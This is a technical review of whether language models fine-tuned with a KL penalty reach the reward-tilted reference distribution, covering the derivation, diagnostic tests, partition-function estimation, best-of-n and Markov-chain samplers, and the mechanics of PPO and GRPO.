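# Do language models fine-tuned with a KL penalty match the reward-tilted reference distribution?

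## What distribution does the theory predict?

In pretraining, a large language model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of documents. In post-training, developers adjust the model until its answers are more helpful, more often correct or less harmful. Much of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, a scoring procedure gives each response a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-reward responses more probable. Many recipes also subtract a penalty for drifting from the model that this training started from.

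Maximising reward minus the KL penalty has an exact solution that can be written in one line. The solution is a probability distribution over responses, so it specifies the probability of every possible response as well as the average reward. Whether trained models reach this distribution is an empirical question, and answering it requires defining the distribution precisely.

### Responses, rewards and the penalty

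A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt and the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to each possible next token. Pretraining raises the probability of the tokens that actually come next in the training text (Korbak, 2024, *Aligning language models with human preferences*). The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and the theory uses only this product. For a fixed prompt, we write π(y) for the probability of a complete response y, so π is a distribution over all possible responses. A different prompt gives a different distribution, and everything below applies to each prompt separately.

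The reward r(y) is a single number for a complete response. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, it comes from a second network trained to predict which of two texts a person would prefer. For mathematics and programming, developers often instead use a verifiable reward, where an automatic check returns 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise.

If developers trained only for expected reward, E[r] = Σ π(y)·r(y), the optimal model would put all its probability on the highest-reward response, or on the few that tie for highest. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse. They stress that neither a better reward nor better exploration would fix it, because even a reward that captured human preferences perfectly would have a degenerate optimum. They concede that in translation or summarisation a reader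 may want only the best output, but they reply that a full distribution lets people measure the model's uncertainty, and that a language model's most likely output is often poor.

Variety has a standard measure, Shannon entropy:

H(π) = −Σ π(y)·log π(y)

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Entropy is zero when one response has all the probability, and it equals log n when n responses are equally likely. Drift has a standard measure too, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL:

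KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y)·log(p(y)/q(y))

KL is zero when p and q are identical and positive otherwise. Because the average is taken over p, KL(p‖q) and KL(q‖p) usually differ, and KL(p‖q) is infinite if p gives any probability to a response that has zero probability under q.

The objective puts these pieces together. Call the starting model π_ref, the reference model; it is usually a pretrained model, or one that has already learned from example answers. Training then tries to maximise

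J(π) = E[r] − β·KL(π‖π_ref)

The second term is the KL penalty, weighted by β, so each nat of divergence lowers the objective by β units of reward. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) take this as the intended objective in *A Comedy of Estimators*, their study of current reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards. They also note that the KL is a sum over every possible response, far too many to enumerate, so in practice training estimates it from samples, adding up the difference in log-probability token by token.

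The penalty does two jobs at once. A lemma in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) splits it:

−KL(π‖π_ref) = H(π) + E[log π_ref(y)]

The objective contains a bonus for entropy and a second bonus for writing responses that are likely under the reference model. The two can conflict. A model that always wrote the reference model's most likely response would do very well on the second bonus but get nothing from the first, because its entropy would be zero.

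### The tilted distribution

To find the maximum, suppose for the moment that training could set the probability of every response freely, subject only to the probabilities adding to one. Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, gives the derivation with a Lagrange multiplier λ for that constraint. The derivative of the objective with respect to π(y) must vanish for every response:

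r(y) − β·(log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + 1) − λ = 0

Solving for the logarithm gives

log π(y) − log π_ref(y) = r(y)/β − (λ + β)/β

The last term is the same for every response, so it only fixes the overall scale. Exponentiating both sides and choosing the scale so that the probabilities add to one produces the answer:

π*(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β)

The theory predicts the tilted distribution, in which each response's reference probability is multiplied by an exponential function of its reward, then divided by the partition function Z so that the probabilities sum to one. The objective is strictly concave in π, so it has only one maximum. Fan requires only that β be positive, that rewards have an upper bound, and that the reference model give some probability to every response the trained model can produce.

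Adding the same constant to every reward for a prompt doesn't change the predicted distribution, because the constant cancels between the numerator and Z. Doubling both β and every reward also leaves the distribution unchanged, so a value of β means little without the scale of the rewards. For example, using β = 0.05 with rewards between 0 and 1 is equivalent to using β = 1 with the same rewards rescaled to between 0 and 20.

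What about a model that has not reached the maximum? Rearranging the formula for π* gives r(y) = β·log π*(y) − β·log π_ref(y) + β·log Z. Put this into the objective. The terms in log π_ref cancel, and what remains is

J(π) = β·log Z − β·KL(π‖π*)

*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) states this as an exact identity for any π that gives probability only to responses with nonzero probability under the reference model. The first term does not depend on the network's weights, so raising the objective is equivalent to lowering KL(π‖π*), the approximation gap between the trained model and the tilted distribution.

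The approximation gap and the KL penalty are both divergences from the trained model, but the gap compares it with the target distribution and the penalty compares it with the reference model. At the optimum, the gap is zero, while the penalty is normally well above zero. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) points out a practical use of the identity. Because reward minus KL penalty differs from the gap only by a constant and a scale factor, it can rank training methods that share a reward, a reference model and a β, even when Z is unknown.

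Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimises the reverse KL, KL(π‖π*), which averages over the trained model's own outputs. A response that the trained model never writes adds nothing to that average, however much probability the target gives it. The forward KL, KL(π*‖π), averages over the target's outputs instead and is infinite if the trained model gives any of them zero probability. Supervised training on example texts minimises a forward KL, with the examples standing in for the target.

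### Four responses

For example, suppose a prompt has only four possible responses, and the reference model is least likely to give the one with the highest reward.

| | Reward | Reference | Tilted, β = 1 | Tilted, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 0 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.003 |
| Response B | 1 | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.094 |
| Response C | 1 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.047 |
| Response D | 2 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.856 |
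| Expected reward | | 0.55 | 0.94 | 1.85 |
| KL from reference (nats) | | 0 | 0.20 | 2.25 |
| Entropy (nats) | | 1.14 | 1.33 | 0.52 |

At β = 1 the weights before normalising are 0.5, 0.3·e, 0.15·e and 0.05·e², and they sum to Z ≈ 2.09. Response D more than triples its probability but is still the least likely of the four. Response B becomes the most likely, although D has twice its reward, because B started six times as probable as D. At β = 0.25 the same rewards count four times as much in the exponent, and D gets most of the probability.

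Tilting the reference distribution toward higher reward can either raise or lower its entropy. As 1/β increases, entropy changes at a rate equal to minus the covariance between reward and log-probability. If high-reward responses start out improbable, this covariance is negative, so entropy rises at first and then falls once tilting has made those responses probable. A fall in variety after training is therefore compatible with the formula, but whether the formula requires it depends on the reward and the reference model.

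*Potential emergence in LLM agents* (Song and Zhu, 2026) derives the distribution at both extremes of β. As β grows without limit, the tilted distribution approaches the reference distribution. As β approaches zero, all the probability moves to the highest-reward responses among those the reference model can produce. If several responses tie for the highest reward, they share the probability in proportion to their reference probabilities, so entropy stays above zero. In the four-response case, D alone has the highest reward, so entropy goes to zero.

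The example also shows that, with a small β, a model can come close to the best possible score on the objective and still have a visibly different distribution from the target. At β = 1, the optimum is 0.74, and the untrained reference model scores 0.55 because it incurs no penalty. A model that always gave response D would earn a reward of 2 but incur a penalty of almost exactly 3, for a total of about −1. At β = 0.25, the optimum is 1.29 and the always-D model scores 1.25, about 3 per cent less. Its approximation gap is only 0.16 nats, yet it never gives three responses that the target keeps, so the forward KL is infinite.

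### Choosing a target and reaching it

Korbak and colleagues read the same formula as Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior, a distribution over texts held before any evidence about preferences. The factor exp(r(y)/β) is the evidence, and the tilted distribution is the posterior. Their appendix derives this for β = 1 by defining an event O whose probability, given text y, is exp(r(y)). This is a valid probability if no reward is above zero, and if rewards have an upper bound, shifting them all by a constant can ensure that. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of y given O as π_ref(y)·exp(r(y))/Z, which is π*. For example, if r(y) is the log-probability that text y is inoffensive, the tilted distribution is the reference model's distribution conditioned on the text being inoffensive.

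The training objective is a lower bound on the log-probability of O. Training can therefore be interpreted as variational inference, a standard method that adjusts a tractable distribution to raise such a bound and so approximate a posterior that can't be computed directly. The algebra holds for any reward, but the interpretation holds more loosely, because a preference model's score is not ordinarily the log-probability of any event and β has no obvious counterpart in ordinary Bayesian updating. Fan therefore uses the term Gibbs posterior, which refers to a generalised Bayesian update with the exponentiated reward as a pseudo-likelihood.

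The more useful part of the paper separates modelling, which means deciding what distribution the language model should have, from inference, which means getting samples from that distribution or something close to it. Exponentiating a reward is only one way to specify a target distribution. A developer who wants a dialogue system never to swear could instead take the reference model, delete every response with a swear word and rescale the probabilities of the rest. The developer could also reach this target without reinforcement learning, by sampling from the reference model and discarding unacceptable responses, which leaves the weights unchanged.

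Each of these tasks can fail. A developer may choose a target that does not capture what people want, for instance because the reward model is wrong, or training may miss a good target. The derivation above let every probability vary freely, but a real network has a fixed architecture and a finite number of weights. Korbak and colleagues note that the posterior may lie outside the distributions such a network can represent, which statisticians call misspecification. Even when suitable weights exist, training may stop before finding them.

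Korbak and colleagues also argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong frame for fine-tuning altogether. They observe that reward maximisation without a KL penalty degenerates, while methods that minimise a divergence without being reinforcement learning, such as Generative Distributional Control, get comparable results. They infer that divergence minimisation explains the success of KL-penalised fine-tuning. This is a reasonable inference about the objective, but their paper is theoretical and doesn't measure how close a trained model comes to π*. Fine-tuning could work well in practice even if the model stops some way short of the posterior.

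The same formula is central to information-theoretic bounded rationality, a theory of decision-making under limited resources in which a prior policy takes the place of the reference model. The theory's objective is a free energy, which is expected utility minus a penalty for departing from the prior. Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015) offer a conceptual justification for this objective in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*.

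### What should be true of a model at the optimum

Researchers can't compare the fine-tuned model's probabilities with π* for every possible response, but they can check consequences of the formula on samples.

**Responses with equal reward keep their reference odds.** For any two responses a and b,

π*(a)/π*(b) = (π_ref(a)/π_ref(b))·exp((r(a) − r(b))/β)

and the exponential equals one when the rewards are the same. In the table, B is twice as likely as C in every column. Song and Zhu's proof shows why. They sort responses into groups and split the KL penalty into a part for moving probability between groups and a part for rearranging it within them. When every response in a group has the same reward, rearranging within the group costs KL and gains nothing, so the optimum leaves it alone. The groups themselves then obey the tilted formula, with each group's total reference probability in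 place of π_ref(y). This helps a good deal in practice, because a researcher can count a few categories of answer where counting individual texts would be hopeless.

If a verifiable reward is 1 for correct answers and 0 for incorrect ones, training should multiply the odds of a correct answer by exp(1/β) without changing the relative probabilities among correct answers or among incorrect ones. A rare but valid proof, for example, should stay exactly as rare relative to a common one. Every response that the reference model can produce should also keep some probability, as long as rewards are finite and β is positive.

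**The log-ratio is a straight line in the reward.** The log-ratio of a response is log π(y) − log π_ref(y), the amount by which training raised or lowered its log-probability. Taking logarithms of the tilted formula gives

log π*(y) − log π_ref(y) = r(y)/β − log Z

The theory predicts that the log-ratios for many responses to one prompt, plotted against reward, fall on a line with slope 1/β and intercept −log Z. In the example at β = 1, the log-ratios are −0.74 for A, 0.26 for both B and C, and 1.26 for D. The intercept varies between prompts because Z depends on the prompt, but the slope should be the same for every prompt. A straight line with the wrong slope means that the model is a tilted distribution for a different β, perhaps because training ended early. Curvature or scatter means that the model is not a tilt of the reference model by that reward for any β.

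**The model lies on the reward–KL frontier.** The frontier is the curve showing the highest expected reward that any distribution can attain at each KL divergence from the reference model. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) proves that the distribution with the highest expected reward under a cap on KL is unique and is a tilted distribution, with the cap determining β. In the example, the frontier includes a reward of 0.94 at 0.20 nats and 1.85 at 2.25 nats.

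They also prove a converse. If a model stays within the cap and its average reward is ε below the best possible, its KL from the tilted distribution is at most ε/β. This bound is useful because average reward and average KL are much easier to estimate than a full distribution. The bound weakens as β shrinks. At β = 0.05, a reward shortfall of 0.01 allows a KL of 0.2 nats, more than the always-D model had.

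For a large β, close to the reference model, the gain in expected reward along the frontier is approximately σ·√(2·KL), where σ is the standard deviation of reward among the reference model's outputs. Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic found that reward grew roughly in proportion to the square root of KL during training, a result Korbak and colleagues listed as unexplained. Small tilts produce that pattern, but it is weak evidence that a trained model matches the tilted distribution, because the approximation holds only near the reference model and a model somewhat below the frontier could produce a similar curve.

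**The predicted optimum does not depend on the training algorithm or path.** Developers mostly pursue the objective with PPO or GRPO, two reinforcement-learning algorithms, or with DPO, which fits a model directly to pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Tan and Hong (2025), in *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models*, emphasise that the form of the optimum comes from the objective, not from any of these procedures. The path should not matter either. Song and Zhu consider training in rounds, where the result of each round becomes the reference model for the next. If every round reaches its own optimum, the exponents add up, and m rounds at a weight of β₀ give the same distribution as a single round at β₀/m. For example, four rounds at β = 1 would turn the reference column of the table into the β = 0.25 column.

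Fan cautions that PPO-style and GRPO-style training optimise surrogates that only approximate the objective. The theory predicts the objective's optimum, π*, so it can be used to test whether those surrogates are good enough. If two algorithms use the same reward, reference model and β but converge to different distributions, at most one of them has reached π*.

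## How can a trained model be compared with the predicted distribution?

For a single response y, every term in the formula is easy to compute except the partition function Z. The reference model gives π_ref(y), the scoring procedure gives r(y) and the trained model gives π(y). Z is hard to compute because it sums over every text the model could write. GPT-2, for example, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so there are roughly 10⁹⁴ possible responses of 20 tokens.

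Written out, the two divergences between a trained model and the tilted distribution are

KL(π‖π*) = E_π[log π(y) − log π_ref(y) − r(y)/β] + log Z

KL(π*‖π) = E_π*[log π_ref(y) + r(y)/β − log π(y)] − log Z

Both KL divergences require log Z. The reverse KL on the first line also requires samples from the trained model, which are easy to generate. The forward KL on the second line requires samples from π*, which researchers rarely have. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) explain in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that to draw even one token correctly from π*, a sampler would have to add up the reward-weighted probability of every possible continuation.

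The reward in these expressions must also be the one used in training. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) defines its target with the true reward but gives the sampler only an estimate of it. A model that exactly matches the distribution tilted by the estimate could still be far from that target.

The simplest way to estimate Z is to sample from the reference model and average exp(r/β). The estimate is right on average, but it's poor when most of the total comes from rare responses. In the four-response example at β = 0.25, Z is about 174, and response D contributes 149 of that. Ten samples from the reference model miss D about 60 per cent of the time. When they do, the estimate of log Z is at most 4.0 instead of 5.16, and the always-D model appears to have an approximation gap of −1 nat or lower. The error is obvious here because the gap is a KL, which can't be negative. With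 a larger true gap, the estimated gap could stay positive, and the model would look closer to the target than it is.

### Bounding log Z from both sides

Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, bound log Z from below and above. Their method grows K partial responses in parallel and concentrates on the promising ones. A learned function, the twist, scores each partial response by estimating the average exp(r/β) it would end up with if the reference model finished it. One run goes as follows:

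1. Extend each partial response by one token, drawn from a proposal distribution. The proposal can be the reference model or a version of it that the twists have adjusted.
2. Give each partial response a weight: the reference model's probability for the new token divided by the proposal's, times the new twist score divided by the old one.
3. Draw K partial responses from the current set in proportion to their weights, so that strong ones multiply and weak ones disappear.
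4. Repeat to the end of the response, and at the last token use the true exp(r/β) in place of a twist score.
5. Average the K weights at each step and multiply the averages together.

The product is an unbiased estimate of Z even if the twists are bad, although bad twists make it noisier. Because the logarithm is concave, the average logarithm of a noisy unbiased estimate is below log Z, which gives the lower bound. For the upper bound, the method includes one exact sample from π* among the K responses and never eliminates it. This sample raises the weights enough that the average logarithm is at or above log Z. The two bounds converge as K grows.

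Zhao and colleagues tested the bounds on ten-token story openings that a classifier rated more than 99 per cent likely to be toxic. It can take hundreds of thousands of samples from the reference model to produce one. The samples used for simple averaging generally contained none, while the learned twists brought the two bounds close together.

The upper bound depends on having that exact sample. If exp(r/β) is a probability, rejection sampling can supply one by drawing responses from the reference model and keeping each with that probability. Zhao and colleagues did this at β = 1 with log-probabilities as rewards. At β = 0.1 they could still generate text but had no exact samples, so they had no upper bound on log Z. The lower bound alone gives a lower bound on the approximation gap, which could show that a model has missed its target but not that it has reached it.

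### Measured distances

They then measured both KLs on three tasks. In the first, TinyStories-33M, a 33-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, generated 20 tokens after "Once upon a time, there was a", and the reward was the log-probability a classifier assigned to the text being toxic. In the second, GPT-2 Medium, with about 350 million parameters, generated 10 tokens of a product review, and the reward was the log-probability of a one-star rating. In the third, an infilling task, the story model generated 15 tokens to lead into a given 10-token continuation. All three targets are tilted distributions at β = 1.

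PPO minimises the reverse KL, while distributional policy gradient (DPG) minimises the forward KL. The third learner in the table samples from the reference model adjusted by twists, which Zhao and colleagues trained with their own contrastive method. All figures are in nats.

| | PPO | DPG | Contrastive twists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic story, KL(π‖π*) | 0.98 | 1.09 | 1.11 |
| Toxic story, KL(π*‖π) | 1.32 | 1.12 | 1.07 |
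| One-star review, KL(π‖π*) | 1.04 | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| One-star review, KL(π*‖π) | 0.87 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| Infilling, KL(π‖π*) | 19.37 | 13.27 | 23.93 |
| Infilling, KL(π*‖π) | 14.07 | 4.90 | 8.87 |

No learner matched its target distribution. On toxic stories, PPO had the lowest reverse KL, as expected from its objective. Its reverse KL was 0.98 nats, or about 0.05 nats per token, which means that PPO gave its own outputs about 2.7 times the probability that the target gives them, as a geometric mean.

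The review results reveal more about why PPO missed the predicted distribution. PPO did worse than the other two methods even on the reverse KL, at 1.04 nats with a 95 per cent interval of ±0.31, against 0.55 ± 0.03 for contrastive twists. Zhao and colleagues gave all the learners the same form, a trainable adjustment to the reference model's token probabilities, so that they would have similar capacity. PPO's model could therefore have represented a distribution at 0.55 nats, so roughly half of its gap came from optimisation rather than misspecification. The infilling results show a larger shortfall of the same kind, although DPG had the advantage of training on exact target samples there.

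The measurement looks fairly solid. With 2,000 samples from each distribution, sampling error on the first two tasks was generally no more than 0.10 nats, and any error in log Z would shift every learner's reverse KL by the same amount. The sum of the forward and reverse KLs doesn't depend on log Z, because it enters them with opposite signs.

It is less clear how well these results apply to ordinary fine-tuning. For the reviews, the learners trained only a small network on top of a frozen GPT-2. PPO ran for 2,048 rounds of updates on the two classifier tasks, and Zhao and colleagues did not tune the number of gradient steps per round. Their main comparison also omits the reference model's distance from the target, so it doesn't show how much closer training brought the models to it.

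Go, Korbak and colleagues (2023) study a wider set of targets in *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization*. Their method, f-DPG, trains a network towards any distribution whose unnormalised probabilities it can evaluate, and it can minimise the forward KL, the reverse KL or other divergences. They applied it to thirteen tasks, such as reducing gender bias and generating code that compiles. They scored each result by several divergences, including the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is symmetric and stays finite when one distribution gives zero probability to something the other allows.

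If some setting of the weights lets the model match the target exactly, every divergence has its minimum there, so the choice of divergence makes no difference at the optimum. In their experiments the choice made a consistent difference, though no one divergence was best throughout. On many targets, models trained on the Jensen–Shannon divergence ended with a lower forward KL than models trained on the forward KL. Misspecification can't explain this, because the network that minimises the forward KL has the lowest forward KL available by definition. Training on the forward KL must therefore have stopped short of its optimum.

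Later theory in *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) separates the same two sources of error, with one term for how well the class of networks can fit the tilted distribution and another for how accurately training minimises the loss.

Few studies measure a trained model's distance from an explicit target distribution. Zhao and colleagues tested models only up to GPT-2 Medium, with responses of at most 20 tokens, much shorter than a typical chatbot answer. Go and colleagues tested models from 127 million to 1.5 billion parameters and found that the differences between divergences persisted as models grew. All of these models are far smaller than current ones, so evidence about large models has to come from indirect tests.

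### Estimating an effective β

A researcher can test the prediction that log-ratios fall on a line of slope 1/β by sampling a hundred responses to one prompt, computing the reward and log-ratio of each, and fitting a line to the log-ratios as a function of reward. This doesn't require summing over all texts to compute log Z, because log Z only affects the intercept. The reciprocal of the fitted slope is an effective β, the penalty weight for which the predicted slope would equal the fitted one.

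The regression can distinguish between failures that give the same value on a single distance measure. Suppose training in the four-response example aims for β = 0.25 but stops early, at exactly the distribution in the β = 1 column. The approximation gap is then 1.6 nats, and a model that had learned to favour the wrong responses could have the same gap. In the regression, only the model that stopped early would give a perfect line with a slope of 1 instead of 4.

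Scatter around the line can also give an estimate of a small approximation gap in a large model, without knowing Z. At the intended β, subtracting r/β from the log-ratio leaves log(π/π*) minus a constant. This remainder should be the same for every response if the model matches its target. If the model is only close to its target, half the variance of the remainder over the model's own samples approximately equals the gap.

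The regression covers only the sampled responses, so the always-D model would produce a single point and the three missing responses would go undetected. Sampling from the reference model would expose responses that training had suppressed, but it would seldom produce rare high-reward responses. A verifiable reward has only two values, and a line always fits two group averages, so it is more informative to check whether log-ratios are equal within each group and whether the slope is the same across prompts.

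### Placing a model against the frontier

Researchers customarily compare alignment methods by plotting expected reward against KL from the reference model, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, note. A model's horizontal distance from the true reward–KL frontier has an exact meaning. Take the tilted distribution π*_b, at some penalty weight b, that has the same expected reward as the trained model. The reward terms and log Z cancel, leaving

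KL(π‖π*_b) = KL(π‖π_ref) − KL(π*_b‖π_ref)

The excess KL at equal reward is therefore the model's divergence from the tilt with the same reward, and no other β gives a closer tilt. In the four-response example, a model with a reward of 0.94 and a KL of 0.30 nats from the reference would be 0.10 nats from the β = 1 distribution, because the frontier reaches that reward at 0.20 nats.

A model can be on the frontier without matching the target distribution, because this test ignores the intended β. The always-D model passes because tilted distributions approach it as β goes to zero, but it is not the target at β = 0.25. A researcher also needs the effective β to detect this mismatch.

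The true frontier is also hard to draw, because reweighting reference samples by exp(r/β) gives the reward and KL of a tilted distribution only when the tilt is mild. At a KL of 10 nats, the tilted distribution makes its typical response about 22,000 times as probable as the reference model does, so a few thousand reference samples would contain almost none of its typical responses.

An alternative is to use the best trained models as the frontier. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) did this with 36 versions of GPT-2 trained to write positive film reviews. Half used a standard estimate of the KL penalty's gradient and half used a less noisy one, with β between 0.01 and 0.1. Models from the less noisy half made up 76 per cent of the combined frontier. Noise in the gradient estimate evidently kept many of the others from the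 optimum, but we can't tell from the plot how far the best models were from it, because the true frontier may be higher.

### How noisy are the KL estimates?

Every test that uses KL(π‖π_ref) is subject to sampling error, because the KL is estimated from samples. The standard estimate is the average log-ratio over the trained model's responses. It is unbiased, but individual terms can be negative, and with few samples the average can be too, even though the true KL cannot.

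Amini and colleagues measured the noise in KL estimates for a GPT-2 model that they had fine-tuned with DPO, using 512 prompts. The KL was 6.76 nats. With one response per prompt, the standard estimate had a standard deviation of 0.16. A popular variant, which adds a correction to keep every term nonnegative, gave 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54. The correction includes the ratio π_ref(y)/π(y), which becomes very large when the trained model produces a response that training made much less likely, such as a negative review.

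Their own estimator reduces the standard deviation to 0.11. At each position in a sampled response, it computes the exact KL between the two models' next-token distributions, instead of using only the sampled token. Language models produce these distributions anyway, so this adds little computation, and the estimate is never negative. The method improves the estimate of the KL penalty term in the approximation gap, but it doesn't help with log Z, because nobody can compute the tilted distribution's next-token probabilities.

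An error of 0.11 nats is small next to 6.76 nats. It matters more in the frontier test, where the result is a difference between two large KLs and may be only a few tenths of a nat. Errors in average reward can matter even more when β is small, because the formula for the gap divides reward by β.

### Best-of-n and its variants

Some procedures approximate π* without training, and their outputs can be compared with a trained model's. The most common is best-of-n, which draws n responses from the reference model and returns the one with the highest reward.

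Beirami and colleagues proved that best-of-n's KL from the reference model is at most log n − (n−1)/n, a formula many papers had given as the exact value. The formula is accurate when the n draws are unlikely to repeat a response, but can be far off otherwise. With two equally likely outputs, the true KL never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula gives 3.6 at n = 100 and keeps growing with n. They also report that in several studies best-of-n gave a better trade-off than KL-penalised reinforcement learning. Where those studies used the formula, any error would have overstated best-of-n's KL.

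How close best-of-n comes to a tilted distribution depends on how reward varies among the reference model's outputs. With a verifiable reward and random tie-breaking, best-of-n is an exact tilt for each prompt. It raises the chance of a correct answer from p to 1 − (1−p)ⁿ without changing the relative odds among correct answers. The β of this tilt depends on p. With n = 4, β is about 0.37 when the reference model is right half the time and 0.64 when it is right a tenth of the time, so no single β in the training objective matches best-of-n on every prompt.

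When every response has a different reward, best-of-n matches the tilted distribution exactly much less often. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, show that for one-token outputs, an exact match requires the density of rewards to rise exponentially up to a maximum. Yang and colleagues had shown that the two distributions converge as outputs get longer if tokens are independent of each other. Balasundaram and Rameshwar extend this result to tokens that depend on a fixed number of preceding ones.

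The extension requires the reward to be a sum of local scores along the text, and n to grow exponentially with length. At 0.05 nats per token, a 200-token response would need n = e¹⁰, or about 22,000 samples. The KL per token between the two distributions goes to zero, but the total KL may keep growing as long as it grows more slowly than length.

Soft best-of-n also draws n responses from the reference model, but picks one at random with probability proportional to exp(r/β). Its output distribution converges to π* as n grows, whereas ordinary best-of-n keeps moving towards the highest-reward responses. For any finite n, soft best-of-n can only return one of the n sampled responses, so it has the same problem with rare responses as the simple estimate of Z.

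Khalaf and colleagues propose Best-of-Poisson, which is best-of-n with n equal to one plus a Poisson random variable. Its one continuous parameter, the Poisson mean, covers the whole range of KL. At equal expected reward, Best-of-Poisson's KL from the reference model exceeds the tilted distribution's by at most 0.007 nats. By the frontier identity, its KL from the tilted distribution is therefore also at most 0.007 nats.

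This figure assumes that rewards are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Khalaf and colleagues argue that little generality is lost, because replacing each reward by its percentile makes any continuous distribution uniform. This doesn't affect best-of-n, which uses only the ranking, but it changes the tilted distribution, which depends on the size of reward differences. Best-of-16 is about 0.002 nats from the nearest tilt when rewards are uniform, but 0.28 nats when they follow a bell curve. These samplers therefore approximate a tilt by percentile very closely, but are less accurate for a tilt by raw scores, which training usually uses.

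### Markov chain sampling

A sampler can also avoid Z by using only the ratio between two responses' probabilities, in which Z cancels. QAlign, which Faria and Smith (2025), in *Sample, Don't Search*, introduce, starts from a response by the reference model. It then picks a random position, has the reference model rewrite everything from there on, and accepts the new version with probability

min(1, exp((r_new − r_old)/β) · length_old/length_new)

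If QAlign rejects the new version, it keeps the old one and proposes another. Over many steps, the distribution of the responses it visits converges to π* for that prompt. Unlike the twist method, QAlign needs no training and no access to token probabilities, so it works on models of a practical size.

Faria and Smith compared QAlign with a DPO-trained model. Both started from the supervised version of Tülu 3 8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, and QAlign used a reward model trained on the same preference data as the DPO model. The researchers generated 1,024 responses per question with each method and chose an answer by majority vote, or by similarity to the other responses on the open-ended task.

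| | QAlign | DPO with voting |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 58.0 | 55.8 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 87.8 | 87.9 |
| TruthfulQA (misleading questions) | 51.5 | 45.4 |
| MMLU-Redux (academic knowledge) | 62.5 | 62.7 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 75.4 | 76.2 |
| Average | 67.1 | 65.6 |

QAlign has the higher average, but DPO is slightly ahead on three of the five tests, and most of QAlign's lead comes from TruthfulQA. The two columns should agree if DPO reached the tilted distribution, QAlign sampled from it accurately, and both used the same reward and β. However, Faria and Smith chose β = 0.5 so that QAlign would accept about half its proposals, not to match the DPO training, and DPO never uses the separate reward model. The differences are therefore weak evidence of an approximation gap, and the near-ties are also weak evidence against one because two quite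 different distributions can have the same most common answer.

QAlign may not have converged either. To change the opening of a response, it has to pick a position near the start, and in a 300-token answer it would pick the first token only about three times in 1,024 steps. Researchers could test for convergence by running several chains from different starting responses and checking whether they agree. If the chains agree and β is matched, QAlign could supply approximate samples from π* for an eight-billion-parameter model, and researchers could compare how often the sampler and the trained model give each kind of answer.

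## Does reinforcement learning with PPO or GRPO reach the predicted optimum?

For a single prompt, the gradient of the KL-penalised objective is

∇J = E_π[(r(y) − β·log(π(y)/π_ref(y)))·∇log π(y)]

where ∇ is the derivative with respect to the network's weights. The expression multiplying ∇log π(y) is the response's penalised reward: its reward minus β times its log-ratio. Following the gradient favours responses whose penalised reward is above average. Under the tilted distribution every response has the same penalised reward, β·log Z, so the gradient is zero. An algorithm whose updates equal this gradient on average can settle at π*. If its updates differ systematically, it will usually settle somewhere else, even with unlimited training.

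### One training step

PPO (proximal policy optimisation) is a general reinforcement-learning algorithm from 2017 that developers later adapted to language models. A typical step goes as follows:

1. Save a copy of the current model, π_old, and sample a batch of responses from it.
2. Score each response, and at each token subtract β times the difference between the log-probabilities that π_old and the reference model give that token.
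3. Compute an advantage A for each token, which measures how much better the response turned out than expected. The expectation comes from a critic, a second network that predicts the penalised reward still to come.
4. Update the weights several times on this batch to raise the average of min(w·A, clip(w)·A). Here w is the token's probability under the current model divided by its probability under π_old, and clip(w) keeps w between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, with ε often 0.2.

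GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which DeepSeek used to train its R1 reasoning model, has no critic:

1. Sample a group of G responses to each prompt from π_old.
2. Give response i the advantage A_i = (r_i − mean)/(standard deviation), using the mean and standard deviation of reward within the group. Every token in the response gets this advantage.
3. Update the weights to raise the same clipped quantity, minus β times an estimate of the KL at each token.

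Clipping departs from exact gradient ascent, but this matters fairly little to whether PPO or GRPO reaches the predicted optimum. With ε = 0.2, a token with a positive advantage stops contributing to the gradient once its probability has risen by 20 per cent since sampling. On the first update after sampling, the probability ratio w is exactly 1, so clipping has no effect. If updates are small, clipping slows the approach to an optimum but doesn't change its location.

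Stale samples are a bigger problem. After the first update, the responses come from an older model than the one being trained, and many large runs add to the delay by generating responses and updating weights at the same time. The ratio w corrects for this mismatch token by token. An exact correction would multiply the ratios of all the tokens in a response, but that product is far too noisy, because a change of 1 per cent per token compounds to a factor of about 21,000 over 1,000 tokens. Shah and colleagues note that none of the four KL configurations they study has an unbiased gradient when samples are stale.

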